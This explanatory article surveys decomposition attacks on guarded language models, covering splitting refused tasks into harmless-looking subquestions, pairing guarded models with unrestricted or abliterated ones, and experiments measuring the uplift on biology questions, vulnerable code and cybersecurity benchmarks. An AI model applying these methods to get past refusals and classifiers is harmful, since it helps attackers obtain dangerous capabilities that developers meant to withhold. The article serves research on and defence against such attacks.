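# Decomposition attacks: harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests to language models

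## What a decomposition attack is

A decomposition attack uses a language model to help with a task that the model would refuse if asked for it whole. The attacker splits the task into pieces that each look harmless, asks for them separately, and joins the answers outside the model. Researchers described the idea for language models in 2023, and in 2024 gave it a name, an algorithm and some first measurements. The attack is hard for developers to prevent because most of their safeguards judge one request or one conversation at a time, and a good split leaves nothing objectionable in any of them.

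### How developers guard a model

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and some of what it learns would help a person planning a crime. Developers put several layers of safeguards between this knowledge and the user. One layer, refusal training, is in the model itself. After the main training, developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on examples of attacks, until it declines requests for things like weapon instructions.

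Another layer of protection is a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the operator can block the unsafe ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two from the AI company Anthropic, one that checks prompts and one that checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt, because some answers seem harmless until one knows the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with critical cybersecurity capabilities, lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live conversation. A guarded model is one with protection of this kind.

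The outer layers work only while the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model computes with, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. They can run it without the filters. They can also undo its refusal training with more training, since both simply change the weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites a case in which less than $200 of further training cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly one percent. People also edit the weights directly to remove the capacity to refuse, a method called abliteration, which can make the model somewhat less capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

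An unrestricted model is one that refuses few or no requests. Attackers have a reason to use a decomposition attack because unrestricted models are usually less capable than the best guarded models. If an attacker had an equally capable unrestricted model, they would give it the whole harmful task directly.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that a model declines to answer. It means little without a description of the test set. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, where a high rate is good, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their classifiers on ordinary customer traffic, where a low rate is good because nearly everyone has an honest purpose. Anthropic reports both kinds of result for Claude Opus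 5.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how answers are graded. In a test published by the Combating Terrorism Center, 27 models gave nearly 2,500 answers to single harmful prompts. Full refusals made up 57%. Another 15% opened with a warning or a refusal and then supplied the content, so a grader who read only the first sentence would have misclassified them.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but studies define that goal differently. Most study jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that make a guarded model produce an output it is meant to refuse. The goal in these studies is the forbidden output, and they need a threshold for what counts as one. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many items on a grading list as the answer of a model without safeguards. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*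 (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) raises the more basic objection that a person can get what they came for without ever receiving a forbidden output. The usual attack success rate would then count the attempt as a failure.

### Splitting, asking, reassembling

Suppose a company is about to buy one of four firms and has instructed its internal assistant, a guarded model with access to calendars and invoices, never to reveal which. Call the firms Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Anyone can look up a few facts about them:

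| Firm | Head office | Business | Accounting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Oslo | shipping | international |
| Birch | Oslo | shipping | American |
| Cedar | Oslo | insurance | American |
| Dogwood | Hamburg | shipping | American |

An employee asks which firm it will be, and the assistant refuses to say. The employee then opens a new conversation and asks where the finance director has been travelling lately. The assistant answers "Oslo", as it would for anyone trying to arrange a meeting. In two more separate conversations, the employee learns from the assistant that the company's new outside lawyers specialise in shipping and that the finance team is studying American accounting rules. Each answer alone fits three firms, but only Birch fits all the answers.

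There may be an innocent explanation, such as the finance director having a sister in Oslo. The employee has a strong suspicion but no proof, though the suspicion may be enough for someone who wants to buy shares before the announcement.

Here the employee did the splitting and reassembly by hand. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) gave both jobs to a second language model. This model writes a batch of subquestions and sends each one to the guarded model, through any input and output filters. It extracts the part of each reply that is relevant to the original question and adds it to a running list. It can then write another batch based on the list, and after the last round it uses the list to answer the original question.

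Two papers from 2026 keep these three steps but set stricter conditions on the pieces. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* requires each piece to be permissible on its own and to be something benign users also request, which rules out odd questions that would give the attacker away. *Magnet* treats the full task as the union of the capabilities that the pieces deliver. The output of one piece may be used in the next, but no conversation history or stated intent passes between them, so no single context contains the whole task.

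The number of pieces is small in practice. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) uses five questions per task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of 253 tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools), uses three to nine pieces per task, with an average of six. To check that the pieces were harmless, it gave each one to three guard models without the other pieces or the original task, which is roughly how a deployed filter would receive it. It also compared the guard models' labels with human judgement on a sample of 150.

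### How it differs from jailbreaks and from planning

A decomposition attack differs from related attacks in that none of the guarded model's outputs, judged on its own, is one the model was meant to refuse. This was true of the conversations about Oslo, shipping and accounting.

Payload splitting differs from a decomposition attack in that the attacker splits the forbidden text but leaves the task whole, then has the model reassemble the fragments and respond. Our employee might split the text of the question about the takeover so that no prompt filter recognises it, but the assistant would still have to reply "Birch", which an output filter could catch. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction.

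Anthropic's experience fits the distinction. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks of this family got past an older pair of classifiers, particularly when the attacker also had the model disguise its answer, but that the attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond. With a classifier that judged prompt and answer together, human testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries (0.00885, down from 0.01871). Disguise also reduced the model's performance. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who asks ordinary questions in ordinary language has no reason to accept that loss, but risks getting answers that can't be combined into anything useful.

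A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the work over several messages, as a decomposition attack can, but it ends with the model producing the forbidden output. The employee would start by chatting about mergers in general and press a little further each time until the assistant named the firm. The whole build-up is in one conversation, where a monitor can read it.

Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists splitting a harmful task across conversations as one jailbreaking strategy. This broader usage does little harm as shorthand, but the narrower one is worth keeping because jailbreaks and decomposition attacks have different remedies. A model that nobody could jailbreak would still tell the employee about Oslo. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) similarly note in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the attacks they studied leave the guarded model's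 safety mechanisms intact.

Ordinary task planning is harder to distinguish from a decomposition attack. A person who breaks a long job into steps and gives them to an assistant also receives no forbidden output, and Glukhov and colleagues (2024) liken their attacker to an ordinary problem-solving program that works this way. The difference is whether the model would have refused the whole task if asked outright, which may be impossible to tell from the individual steps. For example, a secretary booking flights and an employee trying to identify the takeover target can type the same sentence about the finance director, and both seem to deserve the same reply.

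### The censorship argument of 2023

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reached the attack through theory in *LLM Censorship*. They modelled a safeguard as a function *f* applied to strings of text. If a string *x* belongs to the set *P* of permissible strings, then *f*(*x*) = *x* and the user gets it unchanged. Otherwise, the user gets a permissible substitute, such as an apology. They then asked what such a function can guarantee.

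Two of their results concern filters that judge meaning. One rests on Rice's theorem, a 1950s result that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore cannot reliably sort harmful programs from harmless ones. They concede that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, not to real computers, although detecting malicious software is still hard in practice.

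Their other result does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as encryption, and the filter has no information about which transformations the user can undo. Then any harmless-looking string might be a transformed version of a forbidden one. If the filter must treat a transformed text like the original, its only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

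The attack itself, which they called mosaic prompting, needs neither result. They write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*({*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ}),

where the *e*'s are permissible expressions and *S* is the structure that joins them. In the takeover example the *e*'s are the three answers, and *S* is the table of firms together with the idea of crossing names off it. The user can request each *e* in a separate context, so the filter only ever gets one of them to judge, and never gets *S*. This is the strongest part of the paper. The results on meaning show that filters will make mistakes; mosaic prompting works against a filter that makes none, because every approval it gives is correct.

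The paper notes a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots that are forbidden to harm humans together poison someone, each performing an act that looks innocent to it.

They also described an extreme case. If a filter lets through even two different replies, a user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. Naming one of four firms takes two bits. This method requires a model that follows such instructions exactly and a prompt filter that allows them. They thought GPT-4, the leading model of the time, would struggle with it.

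The attack works only if the user knows *S* and knows what to ask, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that the user may not. It gives the example of the alphabet: any secret consists of letters, which every model will supply, but a person who can put them in the right order already knows the secret. Likewise, an employee who had never heard of the four firms would learn only that the finance director has been to Oslo. The argument therefore shows that no filter on single texts can guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how often an attacker gains anything. The paper calls for judging that case by case. It recommends that developers treat the matter as a computer security problem, since security engineers routinely live with threats they cannot eliminate and contain them with access controls and monitoring of users.

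### Two forms of the attack

The 2024 papers addressed the open question by comparing what an attacker achieves with and without the guarded model. The difference is the attacker's uplift. The papers made this comparison for two forms of the attack, which differ in what the attacker lacks.

Glukhov and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who, like the employee, lacks knowledge and gets it from a single model with safeguards. They measured how much the model's answers raised the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question. Their method extracted more information than the jailbreak they compared it with.

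Jones and colleagues studied an unskilled attacker who gives the hard but innocent parts of a task to a capable guarded model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker unrestricted one. For example, an employee who already knows about Birch might want to send a newspaper a polished anonymous tip. The guarded model will not write it, and the unrestricted model writes it badly. But the guarded model will write an elegant article about a merger completed years ago, which the unrestricted model can then rework to be about Birch. In most of their tests, the two models together succeeded more often than either did alone.

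The 2023 argument required every piece to be permissible. When the labour is divided in this way, some pieces can be openly malicious, provided that they are easy enough for the weaker model, so more tasks are open to the attacker. Because the weaker model then produces forbidden text, the test of whether any single output is forbidden has to cover only the guarded model's outputs. In some experiments, Jones and colleagues also had the weaker model propose the innocent tasks, which reduces what the human attacker needs to know about *S*.

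## Getting a refused answer through harmless subquestions

The first measurements of how well subquestions work come from multiple-choice tests. This format is convenient because an experimenter can check whether the attacker picks the right option and how confident the attacker was beforehand. Tests from 2024 and 2025 found that attackers can use subquestions to get answers that a guarded model withholds. Whether subquestions work better than an ordinary jailbreak seems to depend on how strictly the model refuses.

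### The loop and where it fails

In the attack by Glukhov and colleagues (2024), a small open-weight model runs the loop. It receives the forbidden question, the number of rounds, the number of subquestions per round, and a few worked examples of each of its three jobs: splitting a question, extracting facts from a reply, and answering from the stored facts. The experiments allowed two rounds of three subquestions, so the attacking model could send the guarded model six requests.

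Suppose the employee from the takeover example leaves the work to such a model. Its first round of questions includes one about where the finance director has been travelling. The assistant replies with a paragraph about flights and hotels, from which the attacking model adds only "Oslo" to the store. It uses the store to write the second round, so it can drop Dogwood and limit its questions to things that distinguish the three Oslo firms. At the end, it receives the original question again, along with the store, and picks a firm.

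Most failures seem to come from how the question is split. Every subquestion has to make sense without the original question, and small models often write ones that don't. The problem was worst in cybersecurity, where many test questions include code. The attacking model would ask about the code without including it, and the guarded model would reply that it could see no code. Another common failure was a subquestion that simply repeated the original question. This happened more in chemistry because the method needs an answer that can be worked out from other facts, and some chemistry questions ask for a single fact that can't be split.

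The later stages can fail too. A filter may block a subquestion or its answer, so nothing reaches the store. The guarded model may also give a wrong answer, and because the loop doesn't check answers, it stores the mistake as a fact. When the attacking model extracts facts from a long reply, it has to guess which part will matter and may discard the useful part. Finally, even if the store is perfect, the attacking model may reason incorrectly from it and rule out the wrong firm.

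### The 2024 experiment

The questions came from WMDP, a set of 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). They cover knowledge close to hazardous information or a component of it, but leave out the most sensitive material. Glukhov and colleagues kept only the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a guard classifier labelled unsafe. The same classifier filtered the inputs and outputs of the guarded model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers ran the attack five times per question and skipped questions where the attacking model already gave one answer a probability close to 1.

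For comparison, they adapted a well-known jailbreak called PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a forbidden prompt until a second model judges that the target has complied (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *The Jailbreak Tax*). They scored both attacks by impermissible information leakage, which is zero if the attacking model's confidence in the correct answer stays the same, and grows as that confidence rises. The table gives mean leakage and the average number of times the filters fired per attack.

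| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, subquestions | Leakage, PAIR | *p*-value | Flags, subquestions | Flags, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B | chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Subquestions leaked more in all four comparisons, but the chemistry result with Mistral was not statistically significant. If the two attacks were equally effective, a gap at least as large as the one observed there would occur about one time in three. The largest gap, 0.95 against 0.43, is also the least precise, with a standard error of 0.22 on the higher figure.

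The difference in how often the filters flagged the attacks is more consistent. With Mistral as the attacking model, the filters fired about once in every three subquestion attacks, but once or twice in every PAIR attack. Llama 8B, which has had refusal training itself, triggered them much less often with either method, but it also extracted less.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because its prompt must get past the filters while still containing enough of the multiple-choice question to produce a clear answer, and these requirements conflict. A subquestion only has to get some useful information, and the attacker benefits from each one that gets through.

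PAIR may also be a weak baseline. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics so that they could check whether jailbroken answers were correct. The jailbreaks got answers, but jailbreaks that heavily rewrite the request, including PAIR, reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. More capable models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6. A comparison made in 2024 may therefore understate what jailbreaks can extract from newer models.

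In the version published in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 744 questions, now including cybersecurity, and used four guarded models, three attacking models and more filters. Subquestions again leaked more information than PAIR on average and were flagged less often. They also worked on a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, even though this had cut the model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 82% to 44%. Perhaps the subquestions asked for background facts that unlearning had not removed. Biology questions leaked more information than their difficulty would predict, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

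The choice of WMDP raises a more serious doubt, because most guarded models will answer its questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. In the 2024 experiment, the attacker had to avoid a classifier that blocked the questions when asked directly, but with a less sensitive filter the attacker could have asked them directly.

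### Fifty questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues (revised 2026) therefore wrote harder questions and kept those that small models got wrong, Claude refused to answer, and several models that were more compliant gave the same answer to. This left fifty biology questions. The team then attacked seven guarded models, allowing each method twelve calls to the guarded model per question.

Their decomposition attack is simpler than the 2024 loop. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes all the subquestions at once, the guarded model answers them separately, and Qwen uses the answers to choose an option. An improved version uses more subquestions and a copy of Qwen further trained to split questions. The jailbreaks were PAIR, two other methods that look for a single successful prompt, and Crescendo, which uses multiple turns. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

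| Guarded model | Asked directly | Four jailbreaks, lowest to highest | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 1.3–18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7–46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7–67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 32.7–56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 42.0–70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0–88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
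| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.0–86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

GPT-5 refused almost everything when asked directly. One of the four jailbreaks made no difference, and the other three reached 13 to 19%. Decomposition reached 45%, and its improved version reached 51%.

The evidence for the attack is much weaker on the other six models. The basic decomposition attack did worse than the best jailbreak on all six. The improved version did much better than the best jailbreak on o3 and slightly better on GPT-4o. Brown and colleagues also count Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a win for the improved version, but it scored 46.0% and one jailbreak scored 46.7%, so the result is at best a tie. Jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway. Picking the best of four jailbreaks after the fact favours jailbreaks somewhat, though a real attacker can also try several.

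A jailbreak works only if the model fails to refuse the forbidden question. It is the better method against a strong model that often fails to refuse, because that model then works on the whole question. If the model refuses reliably, the attacker has to ask about something else.

### What the pieces contribute

Even the strictest models answered many of the pieces. GPT-5 answered 48.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, although they had correctly answered only about 1% and 3% of the original questions. Brown and colleagues found that success rose with the share of pieces a model answered. But more than half of the pieces sent to these two models still went unanswered, so many of them can't have looked harmless, and an attacker who is refused that often is fairly conspicuous. A better splitter might get more answers from the same models, as the improved version did.

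In a separate test with GPT-4.1 as the guarded model and Mixtral-8x22B as the attacking model, accuracy rose with the number of subquestions. Extra computation could explain this and needs to be ruled out, because more subquestions require more computation, and models often do better on hard questions when they use more of it.

Two results count against that explanation. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the guarded model will answer, splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly. This is unsurprising, because the stronger model never sees the whole question and the weaker one makes the final choice. In a control where Qwen answered the subquestions itself, its score stayed between 28 and 33% however many it wrote. The gain on refused questions therefore came from the guarded model's knowledge.

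The same control helps explain the improved attack's higher score. Brown and colleagues had trained Qwen on 700 examples of a stronger model splitting harmless exam questions into subquestions. The retrained Qwen did no better than the original without a guarded model to consult, but with o3 answering its questions, the improved attack scored 69%, compared with 52% for the basic one. The training seems to have taught Qwen to ask better questions without adding to its knowledge of biology.

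### How much of the score is real help

The 51% score is on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. The attacker also already has Qwen, which gets 28 to 33% on its own. Compared with Qwen alone, GPT-5's help added between 12 and 23 percentage points. This gain is the attacker's uplift, and it is much smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 51%.

The scoring also exaggerates the lead over jailbreaks. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, whereas Qwen can always pick an option at the end of a decomposition attack and will sometimes guess correctly. An attacker whose jailbreak fails can guess too. Guessing on refused questions would raise the score of the best GPT-5 jailbreak from 19% to at most about 39%, assuming every miss was a refusal. That is still below the decomposition attack's 45%, but the gap is much narrower.

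Uplift also depends on which unrestricted model the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models instead of Qwen2.5-7B, using six subquestions per question and little tuning. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, though a Qwen3 model was on the panel that set the answer key, which may have inflated its scores. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, but it started low partly because it refused some questions. An attacker would have removed that refusal training first, leaving less to gain from GPT-5.

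The test has only 50 questions, so the choice of questions gives scores near 50% a standard error of up to about seven points. That error is too small to explain the differences between methods on GPT-5, but it could explain most of those on the other models. The questions were also chosen partly because Claude refused them, which partly explains Claude's low scores when asked directly. Brown and colleagues also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions and found smaller gains on them, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them.

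The answer key came from three models with weaker safeguards, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, rather than from experts. An answer counts as correct if all three models gave it. Models trained on similar text can share a mistake, and an attacker who makes the same mistake then gets credit for it. This probably matters less for comparing attacks, which are all scored with the same key, than for judging how much dangerous knowledge anyone obtained.

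A model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The leakage score partly corrects for such tricks, because a model that uses them starts out more confident. Brown and colleagues' questions seem less vulnerable, since Qwen scored close to chance on them.

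The harder problem is that the multiple-choice format helps the attacker. The model that writes the subquestions is given all four options, so it can write questions about each one. Someone with a real harmful task doesn't start with a list of options. Choosing the right option also falls far short of carrying out such a task.

Later tests do not use this format. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, four language models judge the reassembled answers by comparing them as free text and choosing the one that gives more practical help. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, every model completed more of the harmful agent tasks when it received them in pieces.

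## Pairing a guarded model with a weaker unrestricted one

The subquestion tests measured help for an attacker who lacks facts. In the other form of the attack, the attacker lacks skill and divides the work between two models. Tests of this form mostly grade finished work, such as a program that has to run, so they come closer than multiple-choice questions to measuring what an attacker could do.

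### Who does which part

For the employee's anonymous newspaper tip, the guarded model writes an article about an old merger and the unrestricted model reworks it to be about Birch. The guarded model helps only when the task is too hard for the unrestricted model and most of the difficulty lies in harmless work that the guarded model would do for any customer. If the tip were easy to write, the unrestricted model could write it alone. If the employee wanted the tip to include the price on offer, good writing would not help, because the price is secret.

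Jones and colleagues state the general case in symbols. The attacker has a set of models *M*. Each model *m* turns a prompt *x* into an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A test *r* gives *r*(*o*) = 1 if the output is what the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. The attack proceeds in rounds, and before round *n* the attacker has a transcript of the models, prompts and outputs so far:

*τ* = {(*m*₁, *x*₁, *o*₁), …, (*m*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ₋₁, *o*ₙ₋₁)}

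The attacker's strategy is a function *a* that uses the transcript to choose the next prompt and the model to send it to:

*a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ)

The attacker wins as soon as *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 and loses after *N* unsuccessful rounds. For the tip, *r* checks whether the text is a publishable article about Birch. The attacker queries the guarded model in round 1, then the unrestricted model in round 2 with the first article included in the prompt. Ordinary safety tests cover the case where *M* contains only one model.

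### Why the attacker must be bounded

These definitions don't limit the ability of the attacker *a*. An attacker who could write the article unaided could paste it into a prompt and ask a model to copy it. The output would pass the test, so every model that can copy text would count as misused. The result is meaningful only if the attacker is bounded, or unable to produce the output alone.

Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which this is a natural assumption: when a person fixes a single strategy in advance and runs it on many tasks without stepping in, and when no human can do the task. Their experiments mostly concern the first, automation. The experimenters must follow the same limit, because hints for individual test tasks would add the researchers' own skill to the models' measured performance.

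For a bounded attacker, what counts is the uplift, which Brown and colleagues write, for a set of tasks *T*, as

Δ(*T*) = *r*ₐₜₜₐcₖ(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where the *r*'s are now success rates, with the guarded model's help and without it.

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it can't or won't accomplish the task by itself. A weak model can be safe in this sense because it lacks the ability, and a guarded one because it refuses. They considered defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious output, but thought this both too strict and too lax. A spell-checker that corrects a threatening letter would count as unsafe, while a guarded model that makes serious new crimes possible in combination with an open model would count as safe. Their own definition is also too lax in this way, since two models can each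 be safe when the pair is not, which is what the paper's title refers to.

### The vulnerable-code experiment of 2024

Their largest experiment used models from early 2024 that developers have since replaced. The task was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might slip into a public software project and exploit later. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote 100 programming questions and three possible flaws for each, making 300 cases. A version of Claude 3 wrote each program from a prompt that did not mention the flaw, and a weaker open model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged the results, counting a program as a success only if it worked and contained the flaw.

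One baseline gave a single model the whole request. The other had a single model do both parts in turn, which shows what splitting achieves without a second model. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column shows how often the weaker model refused to do its part.

| Weaker model | Alone | Alone, in two parts | With Claude 3 Opus | Refusals when paired with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
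| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

Opus alone scored zero on both baselines because it refused every time. Pairing it with Llama 2 70B produced the largest gain, 39 points, raising the success rate from about 3% to 43%. Pairing it with Mistral 7B produced a higher success rate, 50%, but a smaller gain of 25 points, because Mistral alone scored 24%.

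The gain came from adding the second model, not from splitting the task. Mistral and Mixtral did worse when they did the two parts separately than when they received the whole request. When Llama 2 70B did both parts itself, it refused only 3% of the time and still nearly always failed, so refusals don't explain its low baseline.

Mixtral gained little from pairing. Its success rate was 25% alone, 31% with Opus, and 24% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the true error is probably larger because the 300 cases share 100 programming questions. The six-point gain with Opus could therefore be chance. Jones and colleagues don't explain why Mixtral did so much worse than Mistral when paired. Mixtral hardly ever refused, so perhaps it broke working programs while editing them.

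Llama 2 13B gained little because it still had its refusal training and refused most of the time, even when given a finished program to edit. A real attacker would use a version without that training, so the experiment understates what this pair could do.

GPT-4 was the only judge, and even some of the researchers struggled to tell whether a program was correct without help from a language model. An unreliable judge could easily produce a six-point difference, but is unlikely to produce a jump from 3% to 43%. A smaller experiment tested whether image generators could make realistic nude images of adults in impossible settings. The researchers labelled these images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had made each one. The pair of generators succeeded 30% of the time, and neither generator alone exceeded 2%.

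The researchers made only weak attempts to jailbreak Claude, and they acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have done better than the pair of models on some tasks. They argue that human attackers have limited ability, and that combining models would still work if jailbreaks became impractical or impossible.

### Letting the weaker model choose the harmless tasks

In the code experiment, a person had to find where to divide the task, but some tasks have no obvious place to divide them. Jones and colleagues therefore tested an automated variant. The weaker model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the malicious one, and the guarded model solves them. The weaker model then attempts the original task, using the solutions as worked examples. For the newspaper tip, the unrestricted model might request reports on three old mergers and then write its own report about Birch.

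The three harmless tasks resemble the original but need not be parts of it. The weaker model gets examples to imitate but still has to do the whole task itself. On 130 tasks that asked for hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with Opus, a gain of 14 scripts. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 2% to 5%, and Opus alone succeeded 1.5% of the time.

Mixtral thus doubled its success rate here, although it had gained almost nothing from finished programs. The best partner on one kind of task may be a poor one on another, so a developer who tests a guarded model with only one weaker model could easily miss a dangerous combination.

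In another test, the models wrote messages meant to turn particular readers against a politician. Adding Opus to Mistral 7B improved results by 5% for a single reader and by 33% when the same messages had to work on two readers at once. GPT-4 played the readers, so the result is weak evidence about persuading real people, but it fits the idea that the guarded model helps more on harder tasks.

With the automated variant, the human attacker doesn't need to know how to split the task, but the attack still follows a fixed plan of three harmless tasks, three solutions and one attempt. Jones and colleagues expected better results from a weaker model that acts as an agent and calls the guarded model repeatedly.

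### Cybersecurity tests in 2026

Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) have since tested such an agent in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, which calls the attack "capability laundering". A local unrestricted model receives the task, acts in the test environment and decides when to ask the guarded model for help. Each question starts a new session, so the guarded model has no record of earlier questions. It also has no access to the target.

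The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, 43 from each. CyBench consists of puzzles from security competitions, which a model solves by finding a hidden string. BountyBench uses known vulnerabilities in real software projects. A solution must work against the vulnerable version and stop working once the official fix is in place. Software grades the solutions in both benchmarks, which avoids the doubts about using GPT-4 as a judge.

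A successful attack proves little if the local model could have done the task alone, or if the guarded model would have done it if asked directly. The experiment therefore has four settings, with up to three attempts at each task. The results from the first three settings determine which tasks count as candidates for uplift.

| Setting | Result required of a candidate |
|---|---|
| Guarded model with its provider's usual safeguards | solves the task |
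| Guarded model with an added policy prompt | refuses the task |
| Local model alone, with the same supporting software | fails the task |
| Local model with access to the guarded model | none: this is the outcome measured |

The added prompt tells the guarded model to refuse offensive security work. It applies both when the guarded model gets the whole task and when the local model consults it on pieces of the task. The supporting software, which keeps notes and recovers from errors, is the same whether or not the local model can consult the guarded one, so it can't explain a difference between those two settings.

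If *C* is the set of candidates, the measure of uplift is

*U* = (candidates solved with consultation) / |*C*|.

All candidates are tasks that the local model failed alone, so *U* is the share of the measured gap between the two models that consultation closes, not a success rate on the whole benchmark.

The guarded models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Abliteration had removed the refusals from all four local models. The number at the end of each local model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

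| Local model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Gemma-4-31B solved more than half of its CyBench candidates, whichever guarded model it consulted. Across all eight pairings on each benchmark, consultation succeeded in 43 of 122 cases on CyBench but only 9 of 83 on BountyBench. Finding the hidden string in a CyBench task may take only one missing idea, whereas BountyBench requires a complete attack that passes a fixed test.

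The totals differ because each pair of models has its own set of candidate tasks. A strong local model solves more tasks alone, so consultation could help on fewer. Gemma's 78% with Opus and 57% with GPT-5.5 do not show that Opus gives better help, because Opus solved fewer of the original tasks and its candidate set is therefore smaller and contains different tasks. Muse-Glimmer solved the same six CyBench tasks with either guarded model.

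### Why the local model's skill limits the gain

The two Gemma models give the clearest comparison. All 14 of the larger model's CyBench candidates with GPT-5.5 were also candidates for the smaller one. With GPT-5.5's help, the larger model solved eight of the 14 and the smaller solved none. With Opus, the larger model solved seven of nine shared tasks and the smaller solved none. The smaller model solved a few other tasks with help, but the larger one could solve those alone.

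Neither size nor unaided ability fully explains the results. Muse-Glimmer is nearly as large as the bigger Gemma model but solved nothing on BountyBench. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen each solved 14 of the 43 tasks alone, but with GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved three of its nine candidate tasks and Qwen solved none.

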